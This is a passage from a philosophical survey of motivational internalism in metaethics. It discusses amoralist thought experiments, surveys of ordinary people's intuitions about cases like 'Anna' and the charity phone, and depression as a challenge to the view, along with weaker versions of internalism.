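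Robert Johnson (2001) objects that we judge hypotheses by how well they explain patterns, so one odd case should not bring back a hypothesis that explains the pattern worse. This is reasonable advice about ordinary empirical generalizations, which can survive an exception or two, but a single exception refutes simple internalism. Johnson also argues that Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet keeps telling him what morality requires. He thinks this makes sense only if she takes moral considerations to have motivating power of their own. But Virginia doesn't know what Patrick is like until he has answered her, and a vivid account of the persecution might stir his pity even if the judgment that he ought to help doesn't move him.

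Johnson also objects that Svavarsdóttir reports that Patrick agrees without showing him doing it, so we can't tell whether the details would be consistent. Skorupski supplies some details by imagining that we ask Patrick whether he would be to blame for doing nothing. If he says no, we may doubt that he understands what a duty is. If he says yes, he ought to accept that he has most reason to help, since it is unreasonable to blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do. Skorupski thinks Patrick could accept even this and remain unmoved, because beliefs about what one has reason to do can go "motivationally dead". He therefore counts Patrick as a convincing counterexample to internalism as Svavarsdóttir defines it. However, he denies that the case shows that moral judgments motivate only through a desire to be moral. A driver who is low on petrol may think that he should stop at the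 next station but drive past it because he has been at the wheel too long, and nobody would infer that he lacked a desire to do what he had most reason to do.

Wallace reads Patrick differently, as someone who accepts that he is obliged to help but denies that this gives him any reason to help. People often take this attitude to etiquette. A man can agree that good manners require a thank-you note and see no reason to write one. Wallace, too, concludes that simple internalism fails.

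Svavarsdóttir's argument shows that internalists need a reason for ruling out amoralists, but not whether they have one. Smith tried to provide one with his argument about the voter who changes sides. Other internalists have tried to show that characters like Patrick are not really amoralists.

### Does the amoralist mean what he says?

In *The Language of Morals*, Hare suggested that people like Patrick use moral words in inverted commas. For example, a man raised among strict opponents of gambling might say that it would be wrong to bet on the match, meaning only that his family would call it wrong. He has correctly reported his family's opinion but has not judged betting wrong himself, so his indifference is no problem for internalism.

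People certainly do use moral words this way. But Svavarsdóttir replies that this is not the most natural way to understand a moral cynic, and that we should adopt it only if we have independent grounds for thinking that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement without being moved. Hare's reading also fits badly when an amoralist disagrees with everyone around him. If Patrick lived among people who saw nothing wrong with the persecution, and he told them they were mistaken, he could hardly be reporting their view.

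Smith argues that amoralists try to make moral judgments and fail, even if they aren't reporting anyone's views. He compares the amoralist to a blind person who can somehow tell the colours of objects by touch and applies colour words as reliably as sighted people do. It is at least disputable whether she has fully mastered the concept of red, because she has never seen red. Even if the comparison shows that applying a word to the right things may not be enough to master it, an externalist has no reason to grant that motivation plays the same role in mastering "wrong" that seeing plays in mastering "red", and the comparison doesn't show that it does.

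Ferreira reports a thought experiment by Prinz with a similar purpose. Mary grows up without any contact with moral ideas and then, as an adult, studies all the great moral theories. She can say what a utilitarian or a Kantian would do in any situation, but Prinz thinks she still does not know whether anything is right or wrong. Later she begins to feel indignation at thefts and to admire acts of charity, and we would then say that she is making moral judgments. But the earlier Mary lacks more than feelings, because she hasn't accepted any of the theories she studied. An externalist would want to consider a Mary who had weighed the theories, concluded that utilitarianism was true, and still felt nothing.

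### Bromwich on what the examples assume

Bromwich thinks that internalists should stop diagnosing amoralists and examine the assumptions behind the examples. One example is the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, whom Richard Joyce uses to make the externalist's point. Eugenie is well brought up and morally sensitive until a pair of libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls the same acts good or wicked, but she is repelled by those she calls good and attracted to those she calls wicked. Many philosophers find it hard to believe in someone so purely attracted to evil. Bromwich's main objection is that we are supposed to infer that Eugenie understands her moral judgments because she still applies moral words to the right things, which Bromwich denies is enough for understanding. The objection applies equally to more believable amoralists like Patrick.

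Bromwich's evidence is an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert speaks fluent English and can pick out sofas as well as anybody. But on reflection he comes to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under considerable weight, and that our memories of people sitting on them are largely delusions. Albert applies the word "sofa" correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is. Since the example has nothing to do with morality, an internalist can use it without assuming internalism.

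It is a good example, but Patrick is not much like Albert. Other English speakers would correct the strange things Albert says about sofas, whereas Patrick says only ordinary things about morality, and Virginia finds nothing to correct in his opinions. Bromwich anticipates this objection and replies that if Patrick lacks only a tendency to act, internalists can use other parts of their theories to explain why the lack matters. For instance, a noncognitivist can say that moral judgments consist of desire-like attitudes, which Patrick evidently doesn't have. That position is consistent, but noncognitivists who rely on internalism to show that moral judgments are desire-like would be arguing in a circle if they used it.

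### Milevski's charge of inconsistency

Milevski, in *The challenge of amoralism*, defends simple internalism more directly. A genuine amoralist, he says, would have to make a sincere moral judgment, be competent with moral concepts, and be completely unmoved. He argues that nobody could consistently be credited with all three, and he relies on two principles:

- **P1:** it is inconsistent to assert a moral judgment sincerely and not to assent to it in one's own mind.
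- **P2:** if someone's evidence is enough to warrant her assent to a moral judgment, it must either give her some motivation to act on it or compel her to admit that she does not really assent.

Externalists can accept P1. The dispute is about P2, which Milevski supports with a story about two friends. Peter convinces Michael that it is wrong to eat animal products. Michael then says that he honestly thinks he should stop eating them, but that the evidence gives him no motivation at all to stop. Milevski expects most of us to find this extraordinarily puzzling. He compares it to G. E. Moore's paradox, which arises when someone says, for example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

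The comparison does not help him much. Moore's sentence is absurd to assert, but what it describes happens constantly, since people often fail to notice that it is raining. Michael's announcement might also be odd to make and yet true. Some people don't find the announcement puzzling. Faraci and McPherson mention vegan philosophers, who often hear people say much the same thing and often believe them.

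P2 looks very much like internalism restated in terms of evidence. Milevski anticipates this objection and replies that externalists have no independent justification for denying P2, because nobody can establish that a person has no motivation at all. People misreport their motives and often misunderstand them. For example, they may judge a motive's strength by how intense it feels, though a calm resolve can be stronger than an intense urge. Psychologists measure motivation by how quickly, forcefully and persistently people act, and these measures don't work for someone who never acts.

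All of this is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have found a real amoralist, but it does not show that amoralists are impossible. We might be equally unable to establish that a man has no trace of envy, yet nobody would conclude that everyone must feel envy. Milevski dismisses Hare's inverted-commas reply on the ground that it assumes internalism, and P2 seems open to the same objection.

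The externalist's examples have a matching fault. Describing the indifferent Patrick as someone who "sincerely judges" that he ought to help assumes that the judgment and the indifference can go together. A neutral description would include only what Patrick says, infers, feels and does, and leave the audience to decide whether he has made a moral judgment. Internalists beg the question if they decide that he has not because he is unmoved, and externalists beg it if they treat his fluent moral talk as enough to show that he has. Without these assumptions, the examples depend on the audience's verdict, about which philosophers disagree.

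### Asking people who have no theory

Philosophers' verdicts may not be very good evidence, because many philosophers hold theories that require a particular answer. Björnsson and colleagues list ways each side could be misled. Someone who finds amoralists possible may be picturing a person who normally cares, or using "judgment" loosely. Someone who finds them impossible may be confusing the unlikely with the impossible, or thinking of the emotions that usually come with moral judgments. People who have never heard of internalism could make these mistakes too, but they have less reason to favour one answer.

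Shaun Nichols first tried to ask ordinary people this question in work he published in 2002 and 2004. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting others and has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care if he does wrong. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85 percent said yes. He concluded that ordinary people do not share the internalist's view of moral judgment.

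Björnsson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online. Only 48 percent answered yes, as did half of a further 40 American college students. One possible reason for the difference is that Nichols's respondents were taking an introductory philosophy class, as he told Strandberg and Björklund (2013, *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*).

Nichols's story had other weaknesses. A man with no emotional reaction to hurting people might still have some faint motive not to hurt them. John's crimes are also so terrible that readers may credit him with understanding because they want to hold him responsible. Finally, Nichols asked about understanding, whereas internalism is about what a person believes or thinks.

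Björnsson and colleagues designed a new story to avoid these problems. Anna is buying a phone, and the cashier offers her two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna thinks that not choosing it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong". She has no impulse at all to choose it, tells the cashier that she doesn't care which phone she gets, and feels no guilt. She lacks compassion and empathy. Since the left phone costs no more than the other, readers can't suppose that she has a moral motive outweighed by self-interest.

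Each participant was asked only whether Anna *understands*, only whether she *believes*, or only whether she *herself thinks* that it is morally wrong not to choose the left phone. The researchers then varied the story. In one version, Anna calls acts wrong only because most people in her society do, which is an explicit case of Hare's inverted-commas use. In others, she tests a new rifle by shooting a hiker or a parked motorcycle, when a cactus would have worked as well. The remaining versions keep the phones but change the explanation for her choice. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question, and the table gives the percentage who said yes.

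| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks empathy, ignores the charity phone | 76 | 46 | 49 |
| Only follows other people's use of "wrong" | 51 | 45 | 20 |
| Lacks empathy, shoots the hiker | 58 | 37 | not asked |
| Lacks empathy, shoots the motorcycle | 62 | 44 | not asked |
| Unmoved, with no explanation | 55 | 36 | not asked |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81 | 70 | not asked |
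| Tempted by a phone in another colour, feels guilty | 85 | 80 | not asked |

The wording of the question mattered. In the original phone story, three quarters of the participants attributed understanding to Anna, but slightly fewer than half attributed belief to her. A wish to blame her does not seem to explain the gap. People were no more likely to say that she understood when she killed a man than when she hit a motorcycle. When the researchers asked another group how much blame she deserved for her choice of phone, the answers had almost no correlation with whether people said she understood. Participants were not answering at random either, since large majorities attributed belief to Anna when the story had her struggle with temptation and give in.

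Björnsson and colleagues think that most of their participants have a broadly internalist idea of moral belief. They discount many of the answers that seem to favour externalism, because people were just as willing to say that Anna "believes" the act is wrong when she was only following other people's usage. If "believes" can mean so little, the 46 percent who said that the Anna without empathy believes the act is wrong may not have meant that she had made a real moral judgment.

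But the answers about what Anna *herself thinks* are evidence against this reading. Only 20 percent said that the Anna who follows other people's usage herself thinks the act wrong, while 49 percent said so of the Anna who lacks empathy. Many participants evidently saw a difference between repeating society's verdict and reaching one's own without caring about it. Hare overlooks this difference in his reply.

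The listless Anna is a problem for simple internalism in particular. She also has no impulse at all to choose the charity phone, yet 70 percent said that she believes it wrong not to. Whether people could see why Anna lacked motivation seems to have influenced their answers. The researchers suggest that we assume by default that moral judgments bring motivation, and make exceptions when we know of something that could have blocked it. They think this best fits some form of conditional internalism, though the groups were small and several differences were not statistically significant.

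### Could Anna think so?

Strandberg and Björklund, who also worked on the Anna studies, had earlier found results much more favourable to externalism. They gave 176 people, nearly all of them students, several short stories about a woman who watches a television programme about a famine and is not motivated "at all, not to any extent" to give money. They asked whether it *could* be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give. They wanted to test the claim of necessity itself in words that non-philosophers would understand.

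In the plain version of the story, 76 percent said that the woman could sincerely judge an act wrong and not care at all. The figure was 79 percent when the story added that she was mentally healthy and functioning normally, 79 percent when she was deeply depressed, and 60 percent when she was apathetic. If people had a conditional internalist's idea of moral judgment, they should have been much less likely to accept this of the healthy woman than of the depressed one, but they accepted it equally often.

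Responses differed only for the psychopath, with 42 percent saying yes. Most of the scepticism came from participants who had never studied philosophy. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that these participants think psychopaths can't make moral judgments at all, perhaps because they can't empathize, and that their answers don't depend on the psychopath's lack of motivation.

They also tested a much weaker view, communal internalism, which allows individual amoralists but holds that moral judgments can exist only in a society where they generally motivate people. In a follow-up study, 101 students read about a society whose members classify acts as morally required much as we do, but are never motivated to do them. Eighty-two said these people could really think the acts morally required.

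Björnsson and colleagues object that "could" is ambiguous. Participants may take the question to be whether, for all we know, the woman thinks she ought to give, and those who find this very unlikely may answer no without considering it impossible. The criticism is fair, but this ambiguity would make too few people appear to accept amoralists, so it can't easily explain why the number was so large. The choice of example may have mattered more. People often watch a famine on television without wanting to give money, but a woman who won't pick up one of two identical phones to feed a child is very strange.

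### Thick and thin belief

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, by Buckwalter and Turri, argues that internalists and externalists have been talking about different kinds of belief. A *thin* belief requires only representing something as true and storing it as information. A *thick* belief also requires something like being glad that it is true, avowing it, or acting in ways that make sense if it is true. On this view, externalists are right about thin moral beliefs and internalists are right about thick ones, so their dispute is merely verbal.

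They tested this with stories about people who stop caring. One is about a politician, modelled on a character of Michael Stocker's, who worked for years to help the poor and has lost all motivation to do so. Another is about a sandwich-shop worker who used to be honest but starts lying about his overtime after his boss has passed him over for promotion several times. Some participants had to say whether the character *believes* he ought to help the poor or, in the second story, tell the truth. Others had to say whether he *thinks* so "at least on some level". The figures are again the percentages who said yes.

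| Story | Believes | On some level, thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who no longer cares about the poor | 60 | 78 |
| The same, when helping would cost him almost nothing | 46 | 69 |
| Politician who never cared about the poor | 0 | 6 |
| Worker who lies about his overtime | 17 | 76 |
| The same, when he knows of no moral reason to lie | 16 | 55 |
| Copy editor who has stopped correcting comma splices | 65 | 87 |

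In the worker's case, changing the question turned a large majority against him into a large majority in his favour. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that the politician's case is milder because helping the poor is an *imperfect duty*, which a person can discharge by doing enough over time, so readers may feel that he has already done his share. The duty not to lie is different, since telling the truth for ten weeks doesn't give a person the right to lie afterwards. For the same reason, they caution against relying on stories about charity, as Strandberg and Björklund did.

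People were also readier to say that the copy editor thinks "on some level" that she ought to correct the commas than to say that she believes it. Because the same gap appears with punctuation, it may have little to do with morality and may come from a general expectation that people act on what they believe they ought to do.

It is much less clear whether the dispute is merely verbal. One question replaced "believes" with "thinks" and also added "at least on some level". In the phone study, which didn't include that phrase, 46 percent said that Anna believes the act is wrong and 49 percent said that she herself thinks so. The added phrase therefore probably explains most of the difference between the answers to the two questions, and we use it of people who are ambivalent or who won't quite admit something to themselves. Participants' answers about the politician who never cared show that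 they didn't apply the phrase to just anyone, but he had no earlier conviction that could have left a trace.

The definition of thick belief is also incomplete. If avowing a belief is enough to make it thick, then Patrick has a thick belief that he ought to help, since he readily avows it, yet he is unmoved. Internalism would be true of thick belief only if the definition included motivation, and then it would be trivially true. Philosophers would still have to ask which kind of belief a person acquires when an argument convinces her that she ought to do something.

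### What a survey can settle about necessity

*Internalism and modal strength* describes Antti Kauppinen's view that experimental findings have little relevance to this debate because internalism is a claim about conceptual necessity. He is right that no percentage of responses could establish a conceptual necessity. Even if every participant had denied that Anna believes the act is wrong, they might all have been treating her indifference as reliable evidence that she lacks this belief, as externalists would expect. A majority saying that she does have the belief wouldn't refute internalism outright either, because people can be wrong about what their own concepts imply, just as many intelligent people reject correct proofs.

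Surveys are still relevant to philosophers' arguments. Internalists and externalists both appeal to what "we" would say about people like Patrick, which is a checkable claim about speakers of the language. The results don't support either side's confidence. They count most against simple internalism, because majorities accepted that the listless Anna and the unmoved television viewer could judge without any motivation. But many people also refused to say that Anna believes the charity phone is the one she ought to choose, and externalists have to explain why. They can say that indifference is usually a sign of insincerity, but that explanation fits the phone story less well, because readers are told what Anna thinks to herself.

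People may have different concepts of moral judgment, only some of which include motivation. In that case, there would be no single answer to whether an amoralist is conceivable, and internalism would be true only of what some speakers mean by "judging an act wrong". But if internalists are making a claim about the nature of moral judgments, as chemists do about the nature of water, then asking people about Anna is the wrong method. Björnsson and colleagues say that such a claim would require a thorough understanding of how moral thinking works, including what happens to it in people whose emotions or motives are impaired.

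## Do depression and weakness of will force internalists to weaken their claim?

Most readers in the phone study thought that the listless Anna still believed it wrong to pass up the charity phone, though a personal crisis had left her with no impulse to choose it. Philosophers used characters like her against simple internalism long before anyone ran surveys. Michael Stocker suggested in 1979 that someone in a deep depression could sincerely judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation at all to do it. Alfred Mele built a longer argument on this idea in a 1996 article, and Lee Overton (1997) quotes its central case in a commentary for an online review forum.

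A woman has fallen into a clinical depression after her husband and children died in a plane crash. For years she had looked after her ailing uncle, believing she was morally required to. She may still believe it, but she now has no motivation at all to help him. She isn't wicked, and unlike Patrick, she used to care. If someone could keep such a belief while having no motivation to act on it, simple internalism is false.

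### Weak will and absent will

Weakness of will is a much less serious counterexample to internalism than depression, though philosophers often list the two together. Suppose a man thinks he ought to visit his father in hospital but stays at home watching football, feeling increasingly guilty. He had some motivation to go, but his desire to watch football was stronger. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, calls this weakness of will with respect to action. Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens, and Hare thought it a tautology that nobody sincerely assents to a command addressed to himself and then fails to carry it out when he can. Internalists can reject both views without weakening their claim, because simple internalism requires only that the man have some motivation to go.

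A case of weakness of will with respect to *motivation*, in which someone judges an act best but is not moved towards it at all, would refute internalism. Milevski points out that this is the same condition as the amoralist's. Externalists need a convincing case of it, and the widow is probably their best candidate.

Internalists usually reply that the widow has a motive too faint to show. According to Milevski, the clinical literature contains no sign that depressed people completely lack moral motivation. The widow might want to help her uncle but be held back by a stronger conviction that nothing she does will make any difference. Milevski takes this explanation from Michael Cholbi, whose *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011) also concludes that depressed people are no counterexample to internalism. Milevski thinks internalists who weakened their claim were giving ground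 to an objection that never succeeded.

This may well describe many real patients accurately. But Mele needs only a possible patient whom it doesn't describe, and the reply commits internalists to the odd claim that depression can weaken a moral motive almost to nothing but can never eliminate it. Depression seems able to take away a person's wish to eat or to see her friends, and it is hard to see why it couldn't take away this motive too.

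Milevski himself gives another reason for caution. Philosophers and pain specialists used to define pain as an unpleasant experience. Then neurologists described pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows damage to the posterior insula, a part of the brain. Patients feel pain but don't mind it, and they typically smile or laugh while doctors test them. Milevski thinks nobody has found anything comparable for moral judgment. But he accepts that pain without any wish to be rid of it was once just as hard to imagine as moral judgment without motivation.

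An internalist could say instead that the widow no longer makes the moral judgment once she has lost all motivation to act on it. Mele replies that depression could presumably remove the motivation that accompanies any moral belief. If a belief that can outlast its motivation was never a moral belief, then perhaps nobody has ever had one. Jon Tresan's comparison with planets would avoid Mele's conclusion, since the widow's belief about her uncle may have counted as a moral judgment only while it came with motivation. But this makes internalism a thesis about when a belief is called a moral judgment. Tresan argues that the usual evidence supports only a version of internalism without the consequences for metaethics that philosophers have drawn from internalism.

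### Two buttons and a distant planet

Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, gives the fullest defence of the view that a faint motive remains. In his view, critics of simple internalism say that it requires only some motivation and then argue as if it required action. If the widow stays at home, that shows only that any moral motive she had was too weak to make her act. Like Milevski, he doesn't think her own report settles the matter, since people easily overlook a motive they don't act on.

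Eggers says that to detect a weak motive, we should imagine a situation where nothing could outweigh it. He takes this method from Hume, who used it to argue that people have some benevolence. Hume imagined someone choosing between the prosperity and the ruin of nations, with nothing to gain either way. A creature with no concern for others would be unable to choose, like a donkey between two equal piles of hay. Any human being we know, however selfish, would choose prosperity.

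In Eggers's version, a man called M thinks that lying is wrong. If he presses button A, the people of a distant planet will be honest with one another, and if he presses button B, many of them will lie repeatedly. M will never live there, nobody will learn what he did, and he feels no compassion for others. Eggers gave about 120 students at three German universities one of four versions and asked what M would do. In the basic version, over 80 percent said he would press A, and fewer than 13 percent said he would be unable to decide.

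An externalist will suspect that the students assumed M had a standing desire to do what is right. Eggers therefore wrote versions in which M has never taken any interest in morality and concludes only now that lying is wrong. The share predicting that M would press A fell to 59 percent in one version and 69 percent in another. It rose to 83 percent when M also concluded that pressing B would lead to a morally worse state of affairs.

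The experiment is awkward for externalists, who must say that someone could judge B morally worse and still be as indifferent between the buttons as between two shades of grey. But the students predicted what M *will* do, and they could expect him to press A simply because people who think lying wrong nearly always mind it. M also isn't depressed. One can imagine the widow pressing A, which would suggest that some motive had survived, but one can just as easily imagine her pressing neither button. Eggers concludes only that simple internalism captures most people's concept of moral judgment better than its rivals do, and that other people have a different concept.

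### Five weaker claims

Many internalists have chosen not to rest their view on the faint motive. As before, J(x) means that x makes a moral judgment, and M(x) means that she has some motivation to act on it. Each version of internalism begins "necessarily, for every x, if J(x), then ...". The table completes the formula for each version and shows what it implies about the widow and about Patrick, who agrees that he is obliged to help but can't be bothered.

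| Version | "... then" | The widow | Patrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | M(x) | Has a hidden motive, or does not judge | Has a hidden motive, or does not judge |
| Rational | M(x), or x is practically irrational | Can judge, but is irrational | Is irrational, or does not judge |
| Normal | M(x), or x is not psychologically normal | Can judge, but is not normal | Is not normal, or does not judge |
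| Dispositional | x is disposed to be motivated | Can judge; depression blocks the disposition | Something blocks the disposition, or he does not judge |
| Communal | x belongs to a community in which moral judgments generally motivate | Can judge | Can judge |
| Purpose | motivating x is a purpose of the judgment | Judges, but the judgment fails in its purpose | Judges, but the judgment fails in its purpose |

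Smith's version requires motivation only of people who are practically rational. Christine Korsgaard, whom Milevski cites, likewise lists rage, grief, distraction and depression among the things that can stop people from responding to reasons they accept. The widow fits this description well. Faraci and McPherson point out that someone in her state also fails to do what she thinks would make *her* feel better, so her motives don't match her overall outlook. Milevski objects that depressed people are not typically delusional and may even judge some situations more accurately than other people do. But that is evidence about their beliefs, and the irrationality Smith and Korsgaard have in mind is a mismatch between what a person accepts and what she is moved to do.

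Patrick is a harder case for this version, because he is calm and nothing seems to have gone wrong with him. Smith (1997) raises the difficulty himself in his comment on Mele. Mele imagines a planet where most adults have a general desire to do what is morally required, and need it to be moved by their moral beliefs. A woman there becomes depressed, and psychologists use lie detectors, brain scans and behavioural tests to establish that she has kept her belief but lost the desire. Smith adds a second woman, who isn't depressed. The same tests show that she has the belief, lacks the desire and is perfectly rational. Smith argues that if the first woman refutes simple internalism, the second refutes the rational version. He therefore warns internalists who prefer the rational version against using Mele's argument.

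The story of the depressed woman seems more convincing than the second story. Most people have some idea of what depression does, whereas the second story stipulates that the woman is completely rational, and the two sides dispute whether someone can be completely rational and yet unmoved by her own moral judgment. Mele (1997) similarly replies that a good independent argument about the nature of rationality could show that no test would ever find the second woman, without ruling out the first, but he had not yet seen such an argument.

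Smith also thinks internalists should have objected sooner, when Mele stipulated that people on his planet need a general desire to be moral before their moral beliefs can move them, because on an internalist view they would need no such desire. Mele answers that, for all anyone knows, human beings work this way too. If internalists insist that moral agents can't be like that, they may have to conclude that none of us is a moral agent.

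James Dreier's version requires motivation only of people who are psychologically normal. The idea is that we can make sense of an unmoved judge only against a background in which judgment and motivation go together. As Faraci and McPherson explain, "normal" here is not a statistical term. The widow learned what duties were while they still moved her. A man who grew up without ethical concepts and then joined a society that has them might learn to follow the conversation without ever being moved. It is more tempting to put his "ought" in inverted commas than hers.

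If that is right, much depends on Patrick's past. If he cared as a boy and grew weary of it, he resembles the widow, but the verdict is less clear if he never cared. Dreier suggests at one point that a lifelong trait is normal for the person who has it. A Patrick who had always been indifferent would then be normal, and defenders of the view would have to deny that he judges anything. Svavarsdóttir has complained that the notion of normality is obscure, which seems fair, since internalists can classify any awkward case as abnormal until someone says what normality is.

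A moral judgment might dispose an agent to act even when depression masks that disposition, just as packing a vase masks its fragility without removing it. Faraci and McPherson note that moral judgments could then be desire-like states, as noncognitivists hold, even if simple internalism is false. One of the formulations in *Weak Motivational Internalism, Lite* (2009) leaves room for this by requiring a *desire* that favours what the judgment recommends, since people have many desires that aren't currently moving them. In *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, Yu defends something similar for reasons unconnected with morality. Yu argues that even people whose depression leaves them feeling nothing plausibly keep desires that the depression masks, and that it is bad for them when those desires are frustrated.

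Swartzer (2015) uses the effect of depression on desires against externalists. Externalists reason that since the widow's judgment remains when her motivation is gone, the motivation must have come from somewhere else, probably a desire. But depressed people also stop pursuing things they want. By the same reasoning, desires wouldn't be a source of motivation either, and no Humean can accept that. Humeans who reply that depression merely stops desires from working have to let internalists say the same about judgments.

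Swartzer seems right that depression cannot show where motivation normally comes from. But his argument doesn't save simple internalism, because even if depression is blocking the widow's motivation, she still judges an act right without being moved to do it. The argument also doesn't help much with Patrick. Something would have to be blocking his disposition to help, and he isn't ill, exhausted or grieving. We could at least wait to see whether the widow's motivation returned as she recovered. Its return wouldn't settle the dispute, however, since an externalist would say that her desire to do what is right had come back.

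Tresan's *The Challenge of Communal Internalism* (2009) discusses the view that moral judgment is necessarily linked to motivation in the group rather than in each individual. On this view, the widow and Patrick can both make moral judgments, provided they live among people who are generally moved by their own. Faraci and McPherson test the idea with Anethicalia, a planet whose inhabitants speak something very like English. They often say that they "ought" to save the dying and care for their children, but none of them is ever moved at all to do so. James Lenman and Matthew Bedke think such people wouldn't have our concept of what one ought to do, while Joshua Gert and Mele disagree.

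The view has stronger and weaker forms. If an epidemic of listlessness spread through a whole country, and people's moral judgments stopped moving them, the stronger form implies that they would all stop making such judgments. The weaker form, which is much easier to believe, allows that they could still make moral judgments, and rules out only communities where these have never moved anyone.

Faraci and McPherson doubt that our reactions to Anethicalia are strong evidence. People presumably keep track of what they ought to do because they care about things like cooperation and one another's welfare. To judge the case, we have to imagine a working society that cares about none of these things but has still developed a moral vocabulary, and then feel sure what its words mean. When Strandberg and Björklund asked students about such a society, most were willing to credit it with moral thoughts.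 Communal internalism also loses much of the original case for internalism. It doesn't explain why we expect the man on the sofa to reach for his wallet when the collector knocks, because it allows any particular person to be unmoved.

Bedke proposes that one purpose of moral judgments is to motivate, and that a state of mind without this purpose isn't a moral judgment. A diseased heart that no longer pumps blood is still a heart because pumping blood is its purpose, while a mechanical pump isn't a heart even if it moves blood well. Hearts get this purpose from their history, since they exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Bedke thinks that moral judgments similarly persist because earlier ones led people to behave in certain ways.

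Bedke offers this as a discovery about what moral judgments are, so it doesn't depend on what speakers find conceivable. His view also handles a case that is difficult for simple internalists. An otherwise virtuous woman judges that she ought to do something, but on this one occasion she isn't motivated to do it. Simple internalists have to say that she didn't really make the judgment, which would be strange. Bedke can say that she made a defective moral judgment.

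An externalist might accept nearly all of this, since moral judgments could have motivation as their purpose even if they all failed to motivate. But an externalist can say that Patrick's judgment may be in perfect order and he just lacks a desire, while Bedke has to find a fault in the judgment itself. The appeal to history also has a drawback, because a being with the wrong history, such as an exact copy of Patrick formed by chance, or perhaps a machine, might make no moral judgments however well it reasoned. Bedke allows that we might end up recognizing two kinds of moral judgment, much as "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals.

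### What "rational" has to mean

An obvious complaint is that the exceptions in these formulas make them trivial. Lillehammer's example of a conceptual link that every externalist accepts is that anyone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, unless she isn't. If "practically irrational" just means "not moved by one's moral judgments", Smith's principle is equally trivial. The neurophilosopher Adina Roskies makes a related argument that internalism is either too weak to be interesting or refuted by patients with brain injuries.

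To escape the complaint that their claim is trivial, internalists need an account of rationality that doesn't mention moral motivation. Faraci and McPherson suggest *structural* rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. Someone who believes both that it is Monday and that it isn't is structurally irrational, whatever day it is. Smith's answer is of this kind, because he has in mind a clash between a person's desires and her belief about what she would rationally want. The claim isn't trivial, since we can look for this clash without first deciding that indifference to morality is irrational.

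But the claim may be false, because it is not clear that Patrick's attitudes clash. He may believe both that morality requires him to help and that, all things considered, he has better things to do. Coherence plausibly demands at most that he be moved by his view of what he ought to do all things considered. Smith has to add that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and that Patrick's judgment already commits him to this. Mark van Roojen has argued that even if moral requirements are requirements of reason, Patrick might not know it, just as people can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O. Smith can reply that the connection between "right" and "reason" isn't a scientific discovery, and that competent users of moral words grasp it implicitly.

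Smith's account of rationality faces a further difficulty. In 1994 he held that an act is right only if *all* fully rational people would want it done in the circumstances, since otherwise what is right would vary with what each of us happens to want. Smith now admits he had no good argument that they would agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (plays on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon). Each makes his beliefs and desires as coherent as he can and takes full account of the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks morality rests on principles people could agree to. To say which of them began from credible premises, Smith would have to assume some of the moral truths he was trying to establish.

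So coherence gives "rational" a meaning independent of morality, but apparently too little content to ensure that rational people want the same things. If Smith added concern for others to the definition of rationality, the charge of triviality would return. He now hopes to find the missing content in the idea of a good agent, meaning one that is good by the standards of its kind, as a good parasite is, rather than morally good. Even if this fails, the link between judgment and motivation might survive. Someone could still believe that every fully rational person would want her to give, and be moved by that belief, but on Smith's analysis the belief would be false.

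Lillehammer suggests a principle that externalists can also accept. If someone judges an act right *and has a reason to do it*, she will be motivated to do it unless she is irrational. This explains why good people reliably do what they judge right, and it doesn't imply that a man is irrational if he ignores a monstrous moral judgment that he has no reason to act on. But it gives up the claim that made Smith's principle internalist, which was that the judgment alone is enough to make indifference irrational.

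### Seeming wrong and believing wrong

In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) argues that internalists and externalists are each right about a different state of mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, so the appearance is not a belief, though it inclines you to form one. Kauppinen finds the same division in moral thought. A convinced utilitarian may believe that a doctor ought to kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients, yet the killing may still *seem* wrong to her.

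Kauppinen calls these moral appearances "intuitions" and argues that they consist of emotions such as guilt and resentment. Because they are emotions, they motivate by themselves, though other motives can defeat them. On his reading, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when the moment comes, doing so doesn't seem right to him, and he lies to protect Jim. Kauppinen holds that moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs and need not motivate anyone. They usually come with motivation because an intuition often produces both the belief and the motivation.

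This makes good sense of the widow, who may have kept her belief about her uncle but lost the intuition behind it. Overton made a similar suggestion in 1997. He thought we wouldn't ask someone in her condition to help us with a moral problem. She could recall her principles and draw conclusions from them, but she would have lost the feeling for right and wrong that people use to check such conclusions. He proposed that internalism is true of the act of judging, which creates both a belief and a motive, and that the belief can outlast the motive. Mele replied that he did not dispute this, since he had only denied that moral beliefs must motivate. The suggestion fits depression that deadens all feeling better than the kind in which people constantly reproach themselves.

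Kauppinen thinks that when a moral belief has no intuition behind it, whether it must motivate a rational person depends on how well she understands it. He agrees with Smith that if someone fully understands what she commits herself to in thinking that she ought to give, she must be motivated to give or be irrational. But people can have a concept while grasping only part of what it involves, and Kauppinen calls the moral beliefs of such people opaque. One of his characters, Frank, has no moral intuitions and trusts his friend Michael on every moral question. When Michael abandons utilitarianism, Frank does too. Only a desire to do whatever is right can explain why Frank's behaviour then changes, and in his case that explanation is not far-fetched. Patrick may have beliefs like Frank's but lack this desire, in which case he is a perfectly rational amoralist.

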